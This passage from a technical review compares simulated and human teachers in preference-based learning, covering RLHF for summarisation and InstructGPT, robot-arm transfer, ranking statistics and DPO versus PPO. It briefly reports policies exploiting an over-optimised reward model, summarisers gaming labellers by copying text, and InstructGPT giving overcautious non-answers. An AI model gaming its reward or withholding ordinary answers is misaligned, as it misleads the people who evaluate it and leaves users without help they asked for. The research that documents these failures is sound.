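The most important test of a simulator for developing preference-based methods is whether it ranks agents as people do. This test requires several agents, including some trained on the simulator, because training exposes the simulator's weaknesses. People should also talk to each agent before and after training, to check that any improvement in simulation also holds for them.

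Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases. Even with the smaller set, a study needs about 350 conversations with each agent to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70%, and their own study collected 495 with a single agent.

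If the simulator is also meant to forecast success rates, its calibration error should be about as small as the error between two groups of people. Researchers should measure the simulator's error separately for different kinds of users and on conversations they did not use to improve the simulator.

A benchmark for preference learning also has to validate its labels. Researchers could have people compare pairs of complete conversations, then check how often the simulated teacher's labels match theirs and whether agents trained on human and simulated labels perform equally well. Metcalf and colleagues ran this kind of experiment for a simulated robot, but none of the dialogue studies described here did.

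## Evidence from robots, people and open-ended tasks

Few researchers validate a simulator before relying on it, so most evidence on whether results carry over comes from methods later applied to harder problems, such as summarising text or opening a real door.

Success with real robots, people or open-ended tasks shows that a method works there. To show that the benchmark was a good guide, researchers would also need to try several methods in both settings, including some that scored badly on the benchmark. If a laboratory tests ten methods in simulation and tries only the winner on a real robot, where it works, the result doesn't show that the simulation helped the laboratory choose, because the other nine might have worked too.

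### From simulated robots to text

The first tests of the 2017 training loop on tasks without a reward function were small. Besides the simulated robot's backflips, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated car to drive with the flow of traffic, again with about an hour of feedback. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), by an OpenAI team that included Christiano, applied the loop to written language. The team fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on four tasks: continuing a book passage in a happy tone, continuing one with vivid physical detail, summarising news articles and summarising Reddit posts.

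Labellers chose the best of four texts instead of the better of two, because reading the prompt takes time and this way each reading yields more information. The Bradley-Terry formula extends naturally to four options:

$$P(\text{option } b \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}.$$

If the reward model gives the four texts scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0, it predicts that the labeller will choose the first one 53% of the time.

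Before using human labels, Ziegler and colleagues tested the method with a simulated teacher. A classifier trained on Amazon product reviews scored how positive each text was, and the teacher always chose the highest-scoring text. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, a small version of the model did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's score.

5,000 human choices were enough for the happy passages. Labellers preferred the resulting model's text to the original model's 88% of the time, and to text from a model trained on the classifier 77% of the time. A model trained on 20,000 human choices was hardly any better.

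The simulated test correctly showed that the algorithm could learn a hidden reward for text. It was a poor guide to the number of labels needed, though the two figures measure different things. Matching direct training on a reward is harder than beating the original model, and the simulated test also used a smaller model. The 77% result shows a more basic problem in that the classifier's scores for positive writing did not match the labellers' judgements. A product review and a scene in a novel can be positive in different ways.

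### Summaries that copied the original

For summarization, Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 human labels per dataset. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to the dataset's human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles.

The model had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the original text 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. A program that copied the first three sentences beat the trained model in 55% of comparisons on Reddit and 60% on news.

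The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and a labeller can check for it quickly. Copying did improve accuracy. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, they found that 26 and 29 from the model trained on labellers' preferences were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained on human-written summaries. But the researchers wanted a different kind of summary, and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) acknowledges that the labellers' preferences "did not always match our own".

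In B-Pref, the same reward produces the labels and scores the agent, so this kind of mismatch cannot occur. Here, labellers from the same company also did both jobs, and the model scored very well. The problem became visible only because the researchers read the summaries themselves. On Reddit posts, two researchers picked the same summary out of four 61% of the time, while a researcher and a labeller agreed only 38% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. (The paper's main text puts the agreement with labellers at 46%, which its table lists as the agreement between two labellers.)

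### The cost of continuous labelling

Christiano and colleagues found in simulation that agents behaved oddly when all the labels came from the start of training. Ziegler and colleagues tested whether the same was true of models that generate text. In one version, labellers judged only the original model's output. In the other, they kept judging the current model's output, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during training.

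Continuous labelling made no difference for the book passages, but for summaries the continuously labelled model won 64% of comparisons on Reddit and 65% on news. The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. Each figure comes from comparing individual training runs, which varied considerably, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Continuous labelling also caused problems that a simulated teacher never causes. Labellers had to answer quickly, and some of a careless worker's labels might enter training before quality checks identified the worker. A fault in any part of the system stopped everything. In one run, a programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model wrote fluent text that labellers would rate as badly as possible. Because labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon produced nothing else. The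 researchers were asleep, and the labellers could not stop the run.

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that labels should come in large batches, with the reward model fixed between batches. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues adopted this approach for Reddit summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They also trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work. Labellers now agreed with researchers on 77% of summary pairs, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

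A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on these labels beat the human-written summaries in 61% of comparisons. A model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries did so in 43%. Summary length explains part of the gain. Adjusting for length lowered the win rate of a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the labels by about 5 points, to about 65%.

These labels took far more work than judgements of robot clips. The training set contained about 65,000 comparisons and took "thousands of labeler hours". Even 2,000 hours would be nearly two minutes per comparison, whereas comparing two robot clips took a few seconds in 2017. A label budget on a control benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the labelling time needed for text.

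One failure seen in the simulated video-game experiments of 2017 recurred in text summarisation, so those experiments were a useful warning of a problem in a very different setting. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies to maximise an early reward model to different degrees, then had people judge the summaries. Quality rose at first and later fell, until the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that people liked less.

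### Requests from real customers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) took the next step towards practical use with InstructGPT, versions of GPT-3 trained mainly on requests that customers had typed into OpenAI's test interface. About 40 contractors wrote example replies and ranked four to nine replies to each request, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per request.

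Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Contractors who had supplied no training labels preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, so the model had not simply learned the habits of particular contractors. The researchers also divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on labels from four of them. These models predicted the remaining group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

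Ouyang and colleagues used real customer requests, had contractors judge the replies, and write that they have "validated alignment techniques from research in the real world". But the contractors had to guess what each customer wanted, and no customer rated the replies. The training requests also came from the test interface, not from products in daily use. Contractors gave priority to helpfulness when labeling the training data, but to truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

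As at the summarisation stage, the instructions to contractors had a side effect on the model. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT gave the answer that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The researchers suspect that the model is overcautious partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts.

InstructGPT is good evidence that preference-based training works for varied requests in ordinary language. It is much weaker evidence that the earlier benchmarks identified the best method for such training, because the team did not test any other method of learning from preferences.

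### How the training loop changed

The table compares the four stages. All of them fit a reward model to human comparisons and then train a policy to maximise its score.

| Part of the loop | Robots and games, 2017 | GPT-2, 2019 | Summaries, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Untrained | Language model | Language model trained on human summaries | Language model trained on example replies |
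| Each question | Two short clips | Four texts | Two summaries | Four to nine replies |
| Choice of questions | Pairs on which several reward models disagree | Samples from the model | No systematic plan | Samples, mostly from models trained on examples |
| Timing of labels | Throughout training | At the start or throughout | In batches | In batches, with little repetition |
| Limit on exploiting the reward model | New labels | KL penalty, sometimes new labels | KL penalty, new batches | KL penalty |

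Active choice of questions disappeared early. In 2017, it had done worse than random choice on some tasks. Ziegler and colleagues only suggested it for future work, and Stiennon and colleagues chose whatever comparisons seemed most useful at the time. In their list of label sources, only about 23% of comparisons included a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The rest came from human writers, models trained to imitate them, and best-of-$n$ sampling. In the 2017 loop, by contrast, every clip showed the agent's own behaviour during training.

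The language-model projects did not use an exploration phase like PEBBLE's. A pretrained language model already writes varied, readable text, so it needs such a phase less than an untrained robot does.

The three papers did not compare versions with and without active queries or exploration, so they do not show that these techniques are useless for language. But many PbRL papers aim to reduce the number of labels by choosing better questions, and InstructGPT succeeded without doing so. By 2026, developers also had other options, including DPO and language models as annotators.

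### Automatic scores and human preferences

The language projects also tested directly whether automatic benchmarks predict human judgements. ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries from models trained by imitation, ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time. On summaries from the better model, trained on human preferences, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

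In the 2019 experiments, the model trained on human-written summaries scored higher on ROUGE than the model trained only on preferences, for both Reddit and news. But labellers preferred the second model 97% of the time for Reddit and 80% for news. Given what the labellers had rewarded, neither result shows which model wrote better summaries.

Ouyang and colleagues ran a larger test of the same kind. They trained one GPT-3 model on FLAN and another on T0, two collections of public language tasks with written instructions, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The researchers think this is mainly because public datasets favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and answering questions. Those tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing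 and brainstorming made up about 57%.

Preference training also lowered GPT-3's scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing in some of the original training text reduced these losses without making the replies less popular with contractors. A developer who watched only the public tests would have seen the model get worse, even though people found its replies much better. The test scores and people's judgments can both be correct because they cover different tasks.

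### SENIOR on a real robot arm

Research on robots has continued to focus on choosing better questions. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, present a method that selects pairs of segments a person should find easy to compare. It has two main parts:

- **Choosing pairs:** SENIOR estimates how tightly the positions of the robot's hand cluster within each segment, and keeps the pairs with the most movement. Among these, it prefers segments that move in different directions.
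- **Exploring:** the agent gets a bonus for reaching positions that are common in the preference data but that it has seldom visited. The bonus is based on the ratio of the two densities and shrinks during training.

The argument for the first part is that people may struggle to judge a robot that barely moves. But the experiments used a scripted teacher that read the simulator's reward and always chose the higher total. Confusing pairs do not affect this teacher, so the experiments cannot show whether the selected pairs are easier for people to judge. They do show that the method also helps when the teacher has no difficulty judging pairs.

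On six simulated Meta-World tasks, with 250 or 1,000 labels per run, the stronger version of SENIOR succeeded 97% of the time on average, compared with 70% for the best competing method and 53% for PEBBLE.

Ni and colleagues then tested six methods on a physical UR5 robot arm. They adjusted the simulator to match the real equipment, trained new policies in it and ran them on the arm without further training. A camera and printed markers tracked the position of each door or box. The table shows success rates in simulation and on the real arm, with 20 real attempts per policy. M-SENIOR is SENIOR combined with MRN, one of the earlier methods.

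| Task (simulated / real) | PEBBLE | MRN | RUNE | M-RUNE | QPA | M-SENIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open door | 95% / 50% | 95% / 55% | 100% / 40% | 100% / 40% | 100% / 30% | 100% / 85% |
| Close door | 95% / 45% | 95% / 80% | 100% / 65% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 95% | 100% / 100% |
| Open box | 80% / 30% | 85% / 35% | 80% / 40% | 90% / 55% | 90% / 35% | 90% / 90% |
| Close box | 50% / 10% | 60% / 30% | 60% / 30% | 65% / 35% | 80% / 35% | 100% / 60% |

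This experiment includes methods that did poorly in simulation, so it tests both how the methods perform and how well simulation predicts real success. Simulated success rates were on average 35 percentage points higher than real ones, close to the 31-point error that Nishizawa and colleagues found for two-armed robots.

The simulator did better at ranking the methods. The table allows 60 comparisons between two methods on the same task. The simulated scores differed in 41 of these. Of those 41, the real arm gave the same order in 30, the opposite order in 9 and a tie in 2. In the other 19, the simulated scores were equal, often because both methods had reached 100%. Four methods opened the simulated door every time, but their real success rates ranged from 30% to 85%. A benchmark cannot distinguish between methods that all solve it, even if its physics is accurate.

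The simulator also predicted real results better on some tasks than on others. For closing the box, where simulated scores were spread out, it ranked no pair of methods in the wrong order. For opening the door, the two methods that scored 95% in simulation did better on the real arm than three of the four that scored 100%. These counts are only a rough guide, because differences of one or two attempts out of 20 could easily be chance.

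Another reason for caution is that Ni and colleagues ran only the best policy from several training runs for each method. The real trials therefore compare six individual policies per task and do not show how reliably each method produces a good one. Someone who needs five training runs to get one good policy may need five times as many human labels. The teacher's labels were also perfectly accurate, and on two simulated tasks success fell sharply when a tenth of the labels were wrong.

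### CRED with simulated users and people

Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, also choose questions, but they include people as teachers. Their robot assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as the length of a route and the distance travelled on grass. It keeps a probability distribution over the weights $w$ and looks for the question whose answer $I$ should reduce its uncertainty most:

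$$\text{information gain} = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_I\big[H(w \mid I)\big],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose two sets of weights are equally likely. If they predict opposite answers and the person never makes mistakes, the answer identifies the right set and provides one bit of information. If the person answers correctly only 73% of the time, the expected gain falls to 0.16 bits. If both sets predict the same answer, the question is useless.

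To find good questions, CRED samples several plausible sets of weights and plans the best route for each. It also changes the environment, for example by replacing grass with gravel, and searches for a layout in which the routes differ in informative ways.

The simulated tests used ten artificial users in each of three settings: landing a spacecraft, carrying coffee across a cluttered table, and delivering food through streets. The correlation between the reward CRED learned and the user's true reward reached 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906, respectively.

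Tung and colleagues then recruited 25 people on a university campus. Each person answered six questions per task with each of three methods, choosing the route they preferred from those drawn as arrows on pictures of the tabletop or street. One competing method showed random routes in random environments. The other, a stand-in for the 2017 loop, followed the robot's current best guess about the reward, with some random deviations. The table gives median results.

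| Measure | CRED | Random routes | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the intended reward, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Match with the intended reward, streets | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing, from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED led in both settings, so simulation correctly predicted the winner, although CRED's advantage over random routes on the table task was not statistically significant. Simulation was misleading about the random routes in the street task, where they were competitive with CRED when the users were artificial but did clearly worse with people. These routes did not have to reach the destination, and Tung and colleagues say that people found them harder to interpret, whereas an artificial user simply calculates the value of any route.

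The small number of questions may also have contributed. People answered only six, while CRED needed about 16 in simulation to learn street preferences well. The random routes might have been weaker with artificial users too after only six questions.

Participants taught preferences assigned by the researchers rather than their own. They were told to keep the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt, and the researchers compared the learned rewards with weights chosen in advance. In the street task, those weights made a stretch of asphalt twice as bad as the same length of grass, once the penalty for distance is included. Participants could not have known this ratio, so part of the measured error may come from reasonable differences in how they understood the instructions.

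### Human labels and physical machines

The two robot papers contain several kinds of evidence:

| Experiment | Source of the labels | Test setting | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENIOR, six tasks | Scripted teacher | Simulator | Success rates |
| SENIOR, four tasks | Scripted teacher | Physical arm | Success rates |
| CRED, three settings | Ten artificial users | Simulator | Match with the true reward |
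| CRED, two settings | 25 people | Pictures of simulated routes | Match with the intended reward |
| CRED, two settings | 25 people | Physical robots | Video demonstration |

Neither SENIOR nor CRED reports success rates on a physical robot trained with human labels. SENIOR provides evidence about the step from simulated to real physics, and CRED about the step from artificial to human teachers. Errors from the two steps could interact. For example, a person's mistakes in judging clips may make the reward model unreliable in the same positions where the real robot differs from the simulated one.

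*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* applies one method to problems ranging from small MDPs to a simulator of sepsis treatment. The method can therefore work in quite different simulators, but experiments on simulated patients cannot show whether doctors' judgements would lead to better care.

The published cases probably give too favourable an impression, because researchers seldom publish failed transfers. If a method does well in simulation and then fails on a robot, its developers may report only the simulation or abandon the project. Ziegler and colleagues are a partial exception, since they called their results mixed and explained how the labelling had gone wrong. Without more reports of this kind, nobody can estimate how often success on a benchmark leads to success in use.

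## How the choice of benchmark changes which method looks best

Researchers can check whether a benchmark ranks methods correctly by also running them on a second benchmark or in practical use and comparing the rankings.

### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. With $n$ methods there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. If $C$ pairs come out in the same order on both benchmarks and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then

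$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give 0 on average.

Shin and colleagues compared five ways of choosing which pairs of segments to show an oracle teacher on their D4RL datasets. One picks pairs at random, and the other four pick pairs for which the reward model's predictions are uncertain. These four estimate uncertainty with either an ensemble of seven reward models or dropout, which runs one model 30 times with random parts of its last layer switched off.

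Each estimate can be used with either of two rules for selecting pairs. "Disagreement" picks the pair on which the predictions split most evenly. "Information gain", which CRED also uses, accounts for how confident the predictions are. If half the models give the first segment a 51% chance of winning and half give it 49%, the predictions split evenly, but the label provides almost no information.

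The table shows average scores in a small maze (Maze2D-Umaze) and in Flow-merge, a simulation of traffic joining a motorway. An agent trained on the true reward scores 100.

| Way of choosing questions | Maze | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, disagreement | 93.5 | 89.0 |
| Ensemble, information gain | 89.2 | 92.1 |
| Dropout, disagreement | 88.0 | 86.2 |
| Random | 78.2 | 110.1 |
| Dropout, information gain | 61.3 | 84.2 |

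Six of the ten pairs of methods have the same order in both columns, so $\tau = (6-4)/10 = 0.2$. Three of the four reversals involve random choice, which came fourth in the maze and first in traffic. Two unrelated rankings of five methods would agree at least this well 41% of the time. That chance falls below 5% only if at most one pair is reversed, which means a $\tau$ of 0.8 or more.

The same calculation works for several experiments described earlier:

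| Comparison | Same order | Opposite order | $\tau$ | Chance of doing as well by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant agents (Shi and colleagues): training simulator and people | 8 | 7 | 0.07 | 50% |
| Restaurant agents: average of six simulators and people | 13 | 2 | 0.73 | 3% |
| AlpacaFarm, six models: simulated and human pipelines | 14 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.8% |
| Robot arm (Ni and colleagues), four tasks: simulated and real | 30 | 9 | 0.35 | – |

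In the last row, 21 of the 60 pairs were tied in simulation, in reality or in both, which lowers tau.

Tau gives every pair the same weight, so swapping the two worst methods counts as much as swapping the two best. A developer who will use only one method can also calculate how far the benchmark's top method falls behind other methods in the other setting. Ensemble disagreement scored highest in the maze, but in traffic it scored 21 points less than random choice.

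### What three runs can show

Each of these scores is an average of only three training runs. If two methods are equally good, all three runs of one will beat all three runs of the other 10% of the time, counting both directions, so even a result that clear doesn't meet the usual 5% standard for significance.

Noise alone can produce many apparent reversals. Suppose one method is truly better than another on two benchmarks, each time by one standard error of the measured difference. Each benchmark then ranks the two methods correctly 84% of the time, and the benchmarks disagree 27% of the time. If every pair of methods were like this, tau would average 0.47. Shin and colleagues kept five datasets because worthless rewards do badly on them, and tau averages 0.48 across all pairs of these datasets. The true order of the methods could therefore be the same on all five.

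Both ensemble methods beat both dropout methods on all five datasets, which would happen by chance about once in 7,800 times if the methods were equally good. The evidence that ensemble disagreement is the best method overall is much weaker. It came first on three of the five datasets, but if all five methods were equally good, there would be a 29% chance of one of them coming first on at least three. Shin and colleagues also write that ensemble disagreement beat random choice on all five tasks, but their table shows it doing worse on the traffic task.

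Their appendix reports the interquartile mean (IQM), which drops the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest. They take this measure from *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). It reduces the advantage of ensemble disagreement over random choice considerably:

| Dataset | Advantage in the mean | Advantage in the IQM |
|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Umaze | 15.3 | 6.7 |
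| Maze2D-Medium | 14.8 | 0.8 |
| HalfCheetah-random | 17.6 | 2.3 |

With three runs, the IQM weights the middle run four times as heavily as each of the others, so it equals the average of the mean and the median. The median is therefore twice the IQM minus the mean. For random choice in the small maze, this gives $2 \times 89.5 - 78.2 = 100.8$, so at least one of the other runs must have scored 33 or less. A single bad run would explain why random choice came fourth. This assumes that both tables use the same runs and scaling, which is doubtful because the same calculation for Kitchen-complete implies impossible negative scores.

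The interquartile mean (IQM) is less sensitive to a single unusual run, but it can hide a real weakness. If a method fails in one run out of four, a user who trains a single robot has a 25% chance of getting a useless one. Results should therefore include the individual runs as well as the IQM.

### Changing the algorithm, the score or the teacher

The ranking of methods can also change when the dataset stays the same. When Shin and colleagues replaced AWR with CQL as the offline algorithm in the small maze, ensemble disagreement fell from first to last with a score of 54.8, and dropout disagreement came first with 102.3. Tau between the two rankings is −0.2, lower than the tau between the maze and traffic rankings. The clear advantage of ensembles over dropout therefore applies to AWR and may not extend to other algorithms.

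The choice of score can matter even more. Shin and colleagues also measured how often each reward model predicted the right label on new pairs. In traffic, the results were the exact reverse of the policy scores:

| Way of choosing questions | Accuracy on new pairs | Policy score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.1% | 110.1 |
| Ensemble, information gain | 86.1% | 92.1 |
| Ensemble, disagreement | 88.1% | 89.0 |
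| Dropout, disagreement | 88.4% | 86.2 |
| Dropout, information gain | 89.3% | 84.2 |

A paper that reported only reward-model accuracy would have recommended the method with the lowest policy score. Accurate reward models probably do not cause bad driving, since the accuracies are close together and tau between accuracy and policy score was 0.2 and 0 in the two mazes.

With human labels in the medium maze, choosing questions at random did slightly better than choosing them by ensemble disagreement, averaging 119.8 against 117.3 over six people. With oracle labels, ensemble disagreement was ahead by 15 points on the scale where the true reward gives 100. But the studies also differed in how many questions were available. The algorithm chose from 100 labelled pairs per person in the human study and from the whole dataset in the simulated one. Shin and colleagues think that selecting questions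 is more useful when there are more to choose from. When they pooled all 600 human labels, the two methods did equally well.

### Query selection in B-Pref

B-Pref includes a more reliable comparison of ways to choose questions, with ten runs per method. Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE on Quadruped with six selection rules. One picked pairs at random, two picked uncertain pairs, and one picked pairs that differed as much as possible from one another, to cover a wide range of behaviour. The other two combined uncertainty with coverage.

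Choosing uncertain pairs worked best. Choosing pairs for coverage alone was no better than choosing at random and took more computation. The teacher that declares ties did so more often for uncertain pairs than for other pairs. Uncertain pairs still led to better agents, so a pair can be informative even if neither segment is better.

This result may depend on the teacher. If uncertain pairs tend to have similar returns, as the ties suggest, they are also the hardest for people to judge. An oracle never mislabels them, so testing with one could overstate the benefit of asking about them.

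Lee and colleagues conclude that "the effects of design decisions are varied depending on the task setups". Their comparison of selection rules isn't enough to support this, because it covers only Quadruped, but the conclusion does fit the mixed results of Christiano and colleagues. Lee and colleagues also tried asking more questions early or late in training, and in most environments this didn't work much better than asking at a constant rate.

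Every algorithm was tuned separately for each environment. For PrefPPO on the arm tasks, the search covered four intervals between labelling sessions and five numbers of questions per session, or 20 combinations. Running each combination once with 20,000 labels would use 400,000 labels, which would take at least 330 hours of human work at three seconds per label. A method that needs this much tuning can come first in a simulated benchmark and still be impractical with people.

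### Human and scripted labels

An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, compared several offline methods with both human and computed labels. Their own method works without a reward model:

1. Train a network to predict which of two segments a person would prefer.
2. Use the network to label pairs from a much larger set of recordings.
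3. Measure the distance between the policy and each segment, defined as the average difference between the policy's actions and the recorded ones.
4. Train the policy to be closer to the preferred segment than to the other one.

The main baselines fit a reward model called Preference Transformer (PT) and then train a policy on it with one of two offline algorithms, IQL or CQL. The table shows average scores over five runs per task, on a scale where an expert scores 100. Each dataset has 100 to 500 human labels.

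| Tasks | Direct method | PT with IQL | PT with CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six walking and running datasets | 78.8 | 67.8 | 62.2 |
| Two datasets of a robot hand turning a pen | 75.7 | 48.0 | 25.0 |
| Two kitchen datasets | 51.0 | 44.1 | 13.2 |

The methods rank in the same order in every row, but the strength of the evidence for that order varies. On the walking and running data, the direct method's lead over PT with IQL is about 2.5 times its standard error. The gap between PT with IQL and PT with CQL there is 5.6 points, with a standard error of about 4.9, so either could be better. On the pen and kitchen tasks, PT with IQL is clearly ahead of PT with CQL.

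An and colleagues then repeated the comparison with an oracle teacher, which they call a scripted teacher. The direct method and PT with IQL scored about the same as before, while PT with CQL fell sharply. They conclude that human and scripted labels are not interchangeable. But PT with CQL was already last with human labels, so the scripted labels seem to have exaggerated how far behind it was without changing the ranking or the best method.

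For the running robot and the kitchen, An and colleagues supplied the human labels themselves, following written rules such as preferring the robot that moves further forward. These labels may resemble a scripted teacher's more closely than an ordinary user's labels would.

### When a corrected benchmark changes the order

An and colleagues left out AntMaze, a popular D4RL task in which a four-legged robot walks through a maze, because they found an error in it. The recordings assume a new random goal in every episode, but the simulator used the same goal each time. They corrected the simulator and retested three methods that learn from the true reward, one of which copies the best 10% of the recordings. Each table cell shows the score before and after the correction.

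| Maze | Copying the best 10% | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, "play" data | 48.7 → 10.5 | 44.7 → 9.8 | 62.0 → 1.5 |
| Medium, "diverse" data | 35.5 → 10.4 | 24.4 → 3.1 | 66.2 → 1.8 |
| Large, "play" data | 12.2 → 11.1 | 11.7 → 5.5 | 59.8 → 14.5 |
| Large, "diverse" data | 10.8 → 8.0 | 5.5 → 4.8 | 55.2 → 11.2 |

IQL was first on all four datasets before the correction and last on both medium mazes afterwards. Noise probably doesn't explain the change, since copying beat IQL by 9 points on the medium maze with "play" data after the correction, about six times the standard error. The original task would probably also have made a preference-learning method that uses IQL look too good.

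Leaving out a faulty task is reasonable, but leaving out any task can affect the ranking. An and colleagues also used only the pen task from a set of robot-hand tasks, because standard offline algorithms do badly on the others even with the true reward. This avoids tests on which every method fails, but it also means that their method's largest advantage, on the pen task, comes from just one of several available robot-hand tasks.

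### DPO and PPO

The best-known dispute about rankings in language-model training is over whether DPO or PPO with a reward model performs better. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) observed that DPO often won on academic benchmarks, while companies had used PPO for ChatGPT and Claude. The paper compared the two methods on a small constructed example, dialogue tasks and programming problems.

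In the constructed example there are three possible replies. The starting model gives each of the first two a probability of 0.5 and never writes the third. The only label says that the first reply is better than the second. If the trained policy gives them probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\ln\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is DPO's scaling constant. The loss reaches its minimum whenever $b = 0$, whatever the value of $a$. A policy that writes the third reply 90% of the time and the first 10% of the time therefore fits the label perfectly, although nobody has ever judged the third reply. PPO's KL penalty rules this policy out, because the starting model gives that reply a probability of zero.

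A real language model gives almost every reply some small probability, so if the penalty is weak, an error in the reward model can still make a rare reply common. The example also shows only that DPO's loss permits a bad policy, not that training will produce one. Xu and colleagues therefore trained small networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight replies. DPO raised the probability of one unlabeled reply from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such replies unlikely.

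For dialogue, Llama 2 7B was trained on 170,000 human comparisons of assistant replies. GPT-4 preferred PPO's replies to DPO's 42% of the time and DPO's to PPO's 30% of the time, with the rest ties. The gap was smaller for iterative DPO, which repeatedly labels the model's new replies with a reward model. GPT-4 preferred PPO's replies 36% of the time and iterative DPO's 28%. On a second dataset, about safety, the better method depended on the measure. Iterative DPO gave safe replies 99.9% of the time and PPO 99.5%, but a separate reward model rated PPO's replies as much more helpful.

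The result for DPO also depended on its data. When the starting model had been trained on unrelated examples, 55.4% of the DPO-trained model's replies were safe. Further training of the starting model on safe replies raised this to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both replies had the same safety label raised it to 95.8%, but made the replies somewhat less helpful. "DPO" in a ranking can therefore refer to versions of the method with very different results.

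PPO's lead was larger on programming problems. The next table covers the introductory problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises. A problem counts as solved if any of five attempts passes its tests. The dialogue score comes from a reward model that Xu and colleagues did not use in training. The dialogue models had 7 billion parameters and the programming models had 34 billion.

| Method | Dialogue score | Programming problems solved |
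|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2% |
| PPO before tuning | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| PPO after tuning | 0.718 | 44.4% |

Tuned PPO ranked first on both dialogue and programming, but the order of the other three methods reversed between the two, so tau is 0. Before tuning, PPO beat iterative DPO at dialogue but lost badly at programming. Three changes to PPO removed this reversal: rescaling its estimates of how good each action was, using larger batches, and slowly updating the reference model for the KL penalty. The tuning raised the dialogue score by only 0.012, so a team that tested only dialogue would have seen little benefit from it.

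Well-tuned PPO therefore outperforms DPO on all three kinds of test. Whether DPO improves on the starting model depends on the test. It did at dialogue, but on CodeContest, a harder set of programming problems, ordinary DPO solved none of the problems, compared with 15.2% for the starting model and 22.4% for PPO.

The programming results are weaker evidence about preference learning than the dialogue results. PPO received a reward of 10 when a program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise, so it used neither preferences nor a reward model. For APPS, iterative DPO learned from pairs built from five sampled programs per problem, plus a dataset solution when all five failed. PPO's usual weakness in preference learning is that it exploits errors in the reward model, and a reward computed from tests has far fewer errors. Xu and colleagues nevertheless write that using the true reward does not affect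 their conclusions. The tables also give a single figure per method with no measure of variation, and no people judged the dialogue.

In other settings the order is different. In Zhang and Ying's robot experiments, DPO with new comparisons scored far higher than a reward model with PPO, though their reward model received no new labels during training. When An and colleagues applied their direct method to a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, people preferred its replies to the original model's 69.7% of the time, compared with 66.7% for PPO. With 300 comparisons per method, the 3-point gap could be due to chance. Neither experiment can be compared cleanly with Xu and colleagues' results, because the direct methods, labels and tuning all differed.

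### Telling a reversal from noise

A change in ranking is evidence that two benchmarks disagree only if both show a clear difference between the methods, in opposite directions. The corrected AntMaze task meets this standard. The HalfCheetah result of Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) probably does too, since RIME beat PEBBLE under random label errors but learned nothing under errors on close pairs. Shin and colleagues' maze and traffic results, with three runs each, do not meet it.

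The number of runs needed depends on how much they vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the usual 5% level, each method needs about

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

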